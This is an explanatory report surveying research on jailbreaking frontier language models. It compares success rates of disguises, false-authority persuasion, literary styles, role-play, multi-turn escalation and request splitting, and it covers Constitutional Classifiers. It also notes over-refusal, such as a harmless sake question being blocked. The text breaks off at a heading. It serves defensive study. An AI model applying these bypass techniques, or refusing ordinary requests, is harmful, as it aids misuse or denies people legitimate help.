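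Some successful bypasses also stay hidden, because people who want to keep using a technique, for harm or convenience, have good reason to keep it from the developer, who would otherwise fix it. So the number of published bypasses is a poor guide to the true number, which could be higher or lower. Developers prefer to publish high refusal rates, and they also rarely give outsiders the prompts needed to check them.

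*Killer Apps* avoids most of this because its testers set the number of conversations in advance and reported all the results, including refusals. Mindgard's post may describe a more serious weakness in Claude, but "a few rerolls" is too vague to calculate a rate from.

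## Which kinds of simple workaround still succeed?

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried simple workarounds on thousands of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and counted the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. Nicola Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, which is independent of Anthropic.

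Simple workarounds exploit different weaknesses. A user can disguise the text of a request, place it in a role-play or story, write it in an unusual style, claim an authority or purpose that would make it legitimate, build up to it gradually, or split it into harmless-looking parts. Franco's test covers some of these methods much better than others.

### The Italian institute's test

Franco began with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, cybersecurity and child safety. A program turned each request into prompts and sent them to the target model through an API. The program ran on an open-weight language model with its refusals removed, so it would write any attack, and no human expert steered it. It used four families of attack, with these success rates:

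| Family | What the program does | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises and templates | Applies a fixed change to the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | Rewrites the request once, adding a reason to help | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement | Rewrites one prompt after each refusal | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
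| Tree search | Writes several versions, keeps the most promising and develops those | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A fast automated scorer flagged answers that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then assessed each flagged answer, and Franco counted a bypass only if at least four rated it harmful. This removed many false alarms. For example, the panel confirmed fewer than one in six of the apparent successes from iterative refinement against Opus 4.8. The rates could still be too high or too low, because the judges differed in strictness, nobody checked a large sample by hand, and the panel did not assess harmful answers that the scorer had missed.

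Some runs are incomplete. Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 but only 27 for Fable 5, because a software fault stopped it. Franco abandoned iterative refinement on Fable 5.1 because of the cost and did not try the static techniques on that model. Therefore, only persuasion and tree search allow a comparison of all three models.

The meaning of "attempt" also varies between families. In the static family, an attempt is a single prompt, and each request got six, one for each technique. In tree search, an attempt is a whole search, which under Franco's settings can use up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts if it starts from a single point. Part of tree search's advantage is therefore that it gets more tries.

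Counting by request makes the comparison fairer. The six static techniques succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. Even if every success was on a different request, they succeeded on only 1.0 percent of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent of those to Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests to Opus 4.8 and over twenty times as many to Fable 5. Franco reports only combined results for the six static techniques, but none of them can have succeeded on more than 1.0 percent of requests to Opus 4.8.

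### Disguised text

A user can bypass safeguards by encoding a request, putting it into a cipher, breaking up its words or translating it. This works when the model can still process the request's meaning but its refusal training does not cover the new form.

Ciphers used to be very effective against some models. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research that includes new tests, report a success rate of 42.5 percent for one cipher technique on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Encodings and ciphers are among Franco's six static techniques, so their ceiling on Opus 4.8 is 1.0 percent. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large fall. Franco concludes that obscuring a request is no longer a viable attack on leading models by itself, which seems right for the well-known methods in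 the test. (Timm and colleagues, by contrast, combined known techniques.)

Ordinary rewording disguises a request less, and its effect is less clear. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared four other versions of each of 370 harmful requests: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent all five versions to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. Of the 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the original, only one showed a clear increase in unsafe answers, with GPT-4o mini going from 7.6 percent in English to 13.5 percent in Chinese. Five showed a clear decrease. The tests could have missed modest effects, but they don't support the idea that translation or paraphrase reliably gets models to give unsafe answers.

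Rewording did matter for individual requests. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 percent of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. To check that this wasn't chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with randomness set to the minimum, and no safe answer became unsafe. A persistent user may therefore get an unsafe answer by rephrasing a request, but cannot know in advance which phrasing will work.

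Rewording affected responses to harmless requests too. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 of them, between 6 and 18 percent went from being answered to being refused. This makes it less likely that rewording in itself weakens safeguards. These models seem to distinguish harmful from harmless requests somewhat inconsistently, so a change of wording can change their judgment in either direction.

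### Unusual style

A person can still recognize a harmful request written as a poem, but it looks very different from the harmful requests that developers usually train on. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, in English and Italian, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62 percent of the answers were unsafe, ranging from zero for GPT-5 nano to 100 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

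Twenty hand-picked poems are a small sample, so the researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08 percent for the prose originals to 43.07 percent for the verse. This is better evidence that style made the difference, because each poem can be compared with its prose version. The effect varied widely between developers. The rate rose from 9.90 to 72.04 percent for DeepSeek's models, from 1.76 to 8.71 percent for OpenAI's, and from 2.11 to 5.24 percent for Anthropic's. One Claude model, Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. "Universal" is therefore too strong a word for the technique. The models tested are also now at least a year old.

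Some of the same researchers later tested why verse works (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*). They removed poetic devices from poems and added them to prose, then checked whether the answers of one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, changed from unsafe to safe or the reverse. No device was decisive. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in those cases making the text rhyme had meant replacing words that typically trigger a refusal with synonyms. Changing the vocabulary directly had a more consistent effect. The model became safer when the researchers put the harmful terms back into the poems, and less safe when they took them out of the prose.

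The researchers also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. These weights showed almost perfectly whether the model was processing a poem or prose, so it did not fail by missing that the text was a poem. The weights were much worse at predicting whether its answer would be unsafe. The model seems to have recognised harmful requests by their familiar harmful words and ordinary phrasing, and the poems had less of both. That may not be true of larger commercial models.

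Newer models are still vulnerable to harmful requests written in unusual styles. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues rewrote requests in five literary and scholarly forms, such as a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, direct requests got unsafe answers 3.84 percent of the time, while the rewritten ones got them about 55 percent of the time. The rate for rewritten requests was 15.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 73.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

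These rates are probably too high. The judges had instructions to count doubtful answers as unsafe, and an obscure prompt is likely to get more doubtful answers than a direct one. Each prompt also set the model an analytical task, such as interpreting the text, so more than the style changed. Even if half of the successes were false alarms, the rate for rewritten requests would still be about seven times the rate for direct ones. Franco did not test literary styles, so it is unclear how Fable 5 would have done.

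### Claimed authority or purpose

A user can also state the request in plain language and lie about the reason for it. They might claim to be a security tester, a researcher who studies coercion, or a novelist working on a violent scene. In Franco's persuasion family, the attacking program wrote one such version of each request and could not retry. Out of 7,826 requests, it succeeded on 235 against Opus 4.8, 33 against Fable 5 and 597 against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, a single reworded prompt succeeded almost as often as a full tree search.

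Some of these bypasses produce answers that look like refusals at first. Franco read a sample of the persuasion answers from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but then gave the harmful information. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to watch out for. The judges were right to count these answers as harmful, since the user still gets the information.

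Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the least robust. Taking persuasion and tree search together, the attacks succeeded in 2.72 percent of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1. (If Franco had required only one or two of the five judges to agree, Opus 4.8 would have come out worst.)

The two Fable models are hard to compare directly because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a newer attacking model and, in tree search, a different program for scoring answers during the search. A higher success rate could mean a better attacker rather than a weaker target. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that a better attacker explains the whole difference. The two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same family. A better attacker should also have raised success rates fairly evenly, but the gap is far larger for persuasion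 than for tree search. Finally, on child safety, tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5.

The argument about evenness is weaker than it looks, because an attacking model that writes better might help persuasion most. The success of a one-shot attack depends entirely on the quality of a single prompt, whereas tree search can make up for mediocre writing with more tries. Still, it would be surprising if a similar-sized attacking model caused all of the eighteenfold rise in the persuasion rate. Franco defends the direction of the difference but not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

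Fable 5 also answered far fewer prompts. It returned some text in 56.1 percent of these attempts, against 76.4 percent for Fable 5.1 and 91.0 percent for Opus 4.8. Franco interprets an empty reply as the model declining to engage, although a separate filter that blocked the answer might look the same from outside. An empty reply can never count as harmful, so it makes sense to look at the answered attempts separately:

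| Answered attempts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

For tree search, most of Fable 5's advantage disappears. It had done well there largely because it often gave no answer, which protects against misuse but is likely to frustrate legitimate users. For persuasion the differences remain, so Fable 5 does seem to have been harder to persuade with a single false justification. If Fable 5.1 lost that strength, as the results suggest, a company that upgrades its assistant to a newer model cannot rely on tests of the old one.

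### Role-play and gradual escalation

In a role-play, the user gives the assistant a character or a story, and the harmful answer becomes part of the fiction. In gradual escalation, the user starts with an innocent question and moves towards a harmful one, with each request going only slightly beyond the last answer. Both suit longer conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks work partly because safety training data consist mostly of short, single exchanges. In their tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a multi-turn technique succeeded 35.5 percent of the time and one-shot persuasion 15 percent.

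The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, a security vendor that sells protection for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, meaning models that outsiders can use but not download. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn tests were much smaller, with about 97 conversations per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the answers. Here are some of the results:

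| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | about 34% | 7.89% |

Most models failed more often in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts, and the gap was often large. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked about equally robust on single prompts, but in conversation GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude. Grok's results also varied greatly with its reasoning setting, which people who use Grok through another company's product may not know.

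All three of Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, were more vulnerable to single-prompt attacks than to longer conversations. This is possible because Cisco's team had chosen some of the single prompts because they already had high success rates, so a model could be weak against them and still hold up well in conversation.

Role-play had the highest average success rate of the five conversational strategies that Conley and Chang compare, at 29.89 percent. Gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04 percent, though it is often thought of as the most insidious technique. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. For every strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points.

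The success of role-play seems to conflict with Franco's results. One of Franco's six static techniques is a stock persona like "Do Anything Now", a script that tells the assistant to play a character without rules. Its success rate on Opus 4.8 is at most 1.0 percent. The results differ partly because Cisco tested other models, without the filters that a finished product might have. The role-play was also different, because developers have had years to train against the well-known stock persona, whereas an attacker in conversation can invent a role that suits the request and adjust it when the assistant objects.

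It's less clear how much adjusting prompts after refusals helps. Franco's tree search did this, but more than half of its successes against each Fable model came at the first of three levels, before there were any refusals to adjust to. Each later level added fewer successes than the one before. Much of the gain seems to have come from trying several framings at the start. However, tree search rewrites a single prompt rather than building up a conversation, so this may not apply to gradual escalation.

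### Division into harmless-looking parts

The simplest way to divide a request is to split it up within one prompt and tell the model to reassemble the pieces. The model and its filters can still read the whole request, and some models have handled this well for a while. Xu and colleagues used a technique of this kind and succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 46 percent of the time on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Splitting is also one of Franco's six static techniques, so its success rate on Opus 4.8 was likewise no higher than 1.0 percent.

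There is much less evidence about users who ask the assistant for each part in a separate question. Studies like Franco's are badly suited to providing it because their judges assess one answer at a time. Low success rates for splitting a request within a single prompt therefore don't show that safeguards would stop a user who spreads the questions over several days or accounts.

### Why false context is harder to train against

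When developers learn of a new cipher, they can encode thousands of known harmful requests with it and train the model to refuse them all. The correct response does not depend on who is asking, because the decoded request is as harmful as the original. Few people have an innocent reason to send a request in cipher, so this training should cause few false refusals.

Developers can't deal with false justifications in the same way, because the assistant usually has to infer intent from the text alone. If they train it to refuse a poisoner who claims to be a pharmacist, it will also refuse a real pharmacist who sends the same message.

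*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) includes two prompts that show how much an assistant's inference about intent depends on wording. The assistant refused, on safety grounds, to answer a question about erasing evidence from a crime scene. When a vaguer version asked about getting rid of some stuff at a place before certain people arrived, the assistant asked for clarification. That is sensible, since the person may only be tidying up before guests come. But a user who wants to hide a crime can reply with an innocent explanation that the assistant cannot check.

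The figures for Opus 4.8 fit this account well. A single false justification succeeded on 3 percent of requests, and a single static disguise succeeded on 0.17 percent. The contrast between stock personas and improvised roles also fits, as far as one can compare different models.

Unusual styles fit this pattern less well, because a poem makes no false claim about the user, and a developer could convert harmful requests into verse for training as automatically as the testers did. Yet literary and scholarly styles still worked on many models in 2026. The most likely reason is that developers train mainly against the disguises they know about. Franco's static techniques had been public for some time, so their failure is good evidence about old disguises but not about new ones. There are also far more possible styles than common ciphers, and training a model on verse may not help it recognize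 a harmful request framed as a theological debate.

Fable 5's results are a more serious problem for the account. Persuasion succeeded on only 0.42 percent of requests, or 0.69 percent of those it answered, so a model can evidently resist false context. Franco's test included no harmless requests, so it did not measure whether Fable 5 wrongly refused those too. Fable 5 may have been better at recognising implausible stories or more suspicious of everyone.

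The cybersecurity results suggest that suspicion is at least part of the answer. One-shot persuasion succeeded on only 1.2 percent of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 15.7 percent of requests about criminal and economic matters, even though posing as a hired security tester is an excellent cover story. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are deliberately cautious, so if they were active during Franco's test, they would have stopped many fake security testers without having to distinguish them from real ones.

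## How much depends on the model and the subject?

Fable 5.1 resisted Franco's false justifications much better on some subjects than on others, and robustness also differs greatly between companies. The best evidence on both differences is FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on four models

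Timm and colleagues started each attack with one of 23 core strategies, which are ways of presenting a harmful request, such as a story or an unfinished document. They then added extras such as a persona, a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The 1,000 random attacks were drawn from all of these combinations, while the tester who assembled the other 500 left out techniques that seldom work.

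In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says that combining techniques matters because most of them fail on their own. An old disguise that almost never works alone can therefore still help an attack succeed against a weaker model.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects. Half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a motive, and half made the harmful purpose obvious. Trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the test ran in three rounds of 8, 24 and finally all 72 requests per subject. An attack had to succeed on at least half of the requests to pass each of the first two rounds. The last round applied the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak.

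Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, whether it was relevant and whether it contained the harmful details requested. Measured against human verdicts on 600 answers, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the acceptable answers and missed 23.6 percent of the real bypasses. The counts below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
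|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 percent and 1.8 percent. The tester had not tailored the attacks to any model or subject, so a more focused effort could probably have done better. Expert and random attacks tended to do well against the same models and in the same subjects, so they mostly exploited the same weaknesses.

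FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), combines the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Each jailbreak is a different combination of techniques, but many share techniques, so Grok has fewer than 448 separate flaws, and one good repair might stop many of these attacks.

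Gemini's weakness to jailbreaks was barely visible in its responses to plain requests. Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak, and counted the model as complying if it gave harmful help even once. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one request, Grok with 15, and Fable 5 with none. Yet nearly half of the expert attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Gemini, while none did on GPT-5.6 Sol.

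The test conditions differed slightly among the four models, and the main difference put the two most resistant models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a disadvantage. They faced the first round at a medium reasoning level, which Timm and colleagues consider easier to attack, while Gemini and Grok ran at their highest level throughout.

### What the dollar figures measure

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on the random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures in the table imply that it spent about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. These totals cover API use but not the work of building the attack toolkit, so someone without the toolkit would need more time or money.

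FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result for Grok by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every subject tested. That figure is an average that counts jailbreaks even if they are universal in only one subject, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first. They imagine an attacker who has their toolkit and tries attacks from it in random order. The attacker tests each one on 8 requests and drops it unless it succeeds on at least 4. Survivors then face a longer test of 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that an attack clears the 75 percent threshold. The expected cost is roughly:

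cost per request × requests used per attack × number of attacks tried before one passes

The estimate includes a correction for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so they help the attacker less than ten different ideas would. With this correction, the median estimated cost across the five subjects is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini.

The formula can't be used for a model on which no attack passed, because the number of attacks needed could be infinite. Timm and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on that number. If a fraction *p* of all the attacks in the pool would work, the chance that *n* randomly chosen attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls below 5 percent once *pn* exceeds −ln(0.05), or about 3. So if 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than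 3 in 1,000 would work, and an attacker should expect to try at least 333 to find one that works. From this limit and the cost of testing each attack, Timm and colleagues calculate a minimum cost of about $14,200.

This is a minimum for the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, the chance of finding one within the first 33 tries would be about 9 percent. The minimum also applies only to attackers who draw at random from this pool. An attacker with a better method might succeed for less, or might find a jailbreak even if the pool contains none.

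The bound doesn't show which of the models whose safeguards held is hardest to bypass, because Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every subject on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini. The true costs could be very different, but the search was too small to distinguish them.

FAR.AI claims a gap of more than a hundredfold by comparing this bound with Grok's $58 average, which is a different measure. If the first-jailbreak estimate is used for both sides, the gap in a typical subject is at least 87-fold for Grok and at least 36-fold for Gemini. The ranking of the models is much more certain than any of these multiples, because it stayed the same whenever Timm and colleagues changed the assumptions behind the estimate.

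The ranking of subjects is less firm because it changes with the measure. Grok's weakest subject by average cost was cybersecurity, at $24 per jailbreak. But cybersecurity was the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed by the first-jailbreak estimate, at $206, and chemistry was the cheapest, at $102. This estimate discounts near-duplicates and attacks that only just pass the threshold, so Grok's cybersecurity jailbreaks may have been numerous but similar or unreliable.

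### What the test left out

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which need a separate search against the live model, with many requests for each attack. Timm and colleagues judged this too expensive to repeat across so many attacks and subjects. Static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, so Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect scores are weak evidence of how they would fare against a skilled person who learns from each refusal. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks.

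Adaptive attacks could also change the order of the models, as they did for Conley and Chang, who found gaps of more than 15 percentage points between single prompts and conversations for eight of their 15 models. More recent evidence points the same way. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026, and it found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. (The article does not give the size of the effect.)

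FAR.AI also left open-weight models out of the test. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading one and is still working out a fair standard for them. The test did not cover AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, or any harmful subject beyond the five.

Because of these omissions, FAR.AI describes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a floor, and a model that meets it may still be vulnerable to everything the test left out. The standard calls for developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these static attacks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails can be broken with techniques that competitors' models already withstand.

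The second half of that argument is convincing. Two companies' products resisted all 1,500 attacks, so a developer whose product failed against hundreds of them can hardly claim the problem is unsolvable. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* adds that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. One company's strong safeguards therefore give the public limited protection while an equally capable model with weak safeguards is on sale.

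### Why biology is better protected

Random search found universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear threats. It found none in biology for either model.

A new version of a model can improve in one subject without improving in others. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. In biology, ten of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall on the newer model. SpaceXAI could truthfully have said that Grok 4.5 resisted biological misuse better, even though a person who wanted help with explosives would have found it no harder to attack.

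The plain requests suggest one reason for the difference. Some never reached the model, because the API rejected them first. This table shows the share that it rejected, averaged over the two halves of the request set:

| Subject | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
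| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies' APIs evidently screen requests about biology. In the other subjects, Gemini and Grok relied mainly on later safeguards, which failed. API screening isn't essential, since GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every chemistry attack even though its API let through 99 percent of the requests in that subject. Partial screening isn't enough either, because Grok's API rejected 39 percent of the chemistry requests and the attacks still succeeded.

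Fable 5's API rejected all of these harmful requests, but the test included no harmless ones, so it didn't measure false refusals. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model.

The automated graders might also have made biology look stronger than it is, because they missed a third of the real bypasses in that subject, compared with 11 percent in cybersecurity. These misses can't have been spread evenly. If they had been, even an attack that succeeded on every biology request would have scored only 67 percent, too low to count as universal, yet the test found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. It also found plenty in explosives, where the graders missed 27 percent of real bypasses and an even spread would have ruled them out too. The misses may have hidden some universal jailbreaks, but they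 are unlikely to explain the whole difference between biology and the other subjects.

Gleave offers several explanations for the differences between subjects in The Cognitive Revolution. Developers started with biology, the focus of their voluntary commitments, and safeguards take about a year of repeated work before they are ready for a product. Harmful requests are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology. In chemistry, international conventions already name the warfare agents, and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, much of which has ordinary industrial uses. In cybersecurity, malicious code can look very much like legitimate system software, and developers don't want to block programmers, who bring in much of their revenue.

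The companies also disagree about which failures are urgent. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported what it considered serious universal jailbreaks, one developer replied that fixing them was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. Some of the gap between models may therefore come from deliberate choices about what to protect.

Even on a subject that a company has chosen to guard, its safeguards may not use all the evidence in a request. None of the four models complied with any plain request that made its harmful purpose obvious. With a jailbreak, however, it was barely harder to get an answer to such a request than to one that gave no motive. Gleave suggests that developers may see little point in training harder against stated intent, because an attacker can simply leave it out. He also thinks they may have missed an easy improvement, since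 a person working on a long project will find it hard to hide the purpose throughout.

The UK's AI Security Institute found an even sharper contrast within a single, unnamed model. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, its researcher Xander Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests (Davies, 2025). He attributes the difference to the company's investment in safeguards against a narrow set of requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others.

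In these examples, the time an attack took differed thirtyfold between subjects and tenfold between companies. They are only illustrations, and Davies calls time a rough measure, which presumably depends on who is attacking and what they already know. But they show that a single robustness score for a model can hide differences between subjects that are larger than the differences between companies.

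### Capability and robustness

Davies says his team has not yet seen evidence that greater capability is the main cause of improvement in safeguards. He says that when he entered the field, people predicted that safeguards would improve automatically as models became more intelligent, because a more capable model should be better at recognising attempts to trick it.

Davies used data from a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models in a range of situations. He compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be more robust, but the correlation was weak. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

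Davies acknowledges that GPQA is a flawed measure of capability, and a better one might give a stronger correlation. The figure also doesn't show what would happen if two companies put equal effort into safeguards and one had the more capable model. But a buyer could not have predicted a model's robustness at all well from its GPQA science score. Newer models are not reliably more robust either, since Grok 4.5 had mixed results and Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's test.

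The evidence on whether reasoning makes models safer is mixed. Timm and colleagues attribute its protective effect to the model having more opportunity to notice the trick and a monitor having more text to check, and Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast fit this. But *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports on a study from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford that challenges the assumption that better reasoning makes models safer. Both can be true if reasoning helps against familiar tricks but gives attackers something new to exploit, in which case its net effect would depend on the attack.

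### Strong in a report, weak on social media

Because of these differences between subjects, a model can look robust in its developer's report and fragile on social media in the same week. The report, called a system card, is published with a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. If the card concentrates on biological misuse, it may accurately report that expert testers struggled for hours to bypass the safeguards. Users then try other kinds of requests, bypass the safeguards on some of them in ten minutes, and post the results. Davies gives this as a reason people outside the field find it hard to tell how secure models are.

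The strength of OpenAI's safeguards also appeared to vary by subject in July 2026. In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 could be made to give written help with weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI's model withstood every attack. On 14 July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a simple prompt which had got graphic images out of ChatGPT also worked on Grok. The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content.

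Settings can produce the same kind of contradiction. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card disclosing a difference as large as the one between Grok with and without reasoning. Reasoning was off by default, so two people could honestly report opposite experiences of the same product.

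People sometimes disagree about whether a safeguard failed, as they did in June 2026 over a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. The model had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems, but agreed to fix it when asked, and some manual steps followed. The security expert Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Defenders need to fix insecure code, and a model that refused to do so would leave the flaws for attackers to find.

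## How do the strongest protections work, and how long do they hold against experts?

The best-documented protection against jailbreaks is a family of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presents a successor that needs far less computation. Anthropic's researchers did this work, but the company also paid outsiders to attack the filters and published the results, including successful attacks.

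### How written rules become a filter

To train a filter, a developer needs many examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Real conversations with people seeking help with weapons are scarce and sensitive, so Anthropic's staff start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. A rule might allow questions about how vaccines work but block questions about making a virus more contagious. A language model then writes requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they block, and rewrites many of them in other languages and in the styles of known jailbreaks. The filter learns from these synthetic examples.

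The staff change what the filter blocks by changing its rules. In summer 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. The training examples reflect the rules and the jailbreaks that the staff already know about, so a new kind of disguise may still get through.

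The first version paired an input classifier with an output classifier that could stop an answer partway. When Sharma and colleagues tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on a model, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They required about 23 percent more computing power, and the refusal rate on real traffic was 0.38 percent.

### Two public trials of the first version

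Those 10,000 prompts were a fixed set, so Anthropic also invited people to attack the classifiers and adapt as they went. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They were looking for one technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable in a product, which must have made the attackers' task harder.

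In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and let anyone try to get through eight levels, each with its own harmful question. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two trials involved different people and questions, so they don't isolate the effect of reducing false refusals. Still, one would expect this result if some of the prototype's strength came from blocking nearly everything suspicious.

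In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a fully automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

### What the successor changed

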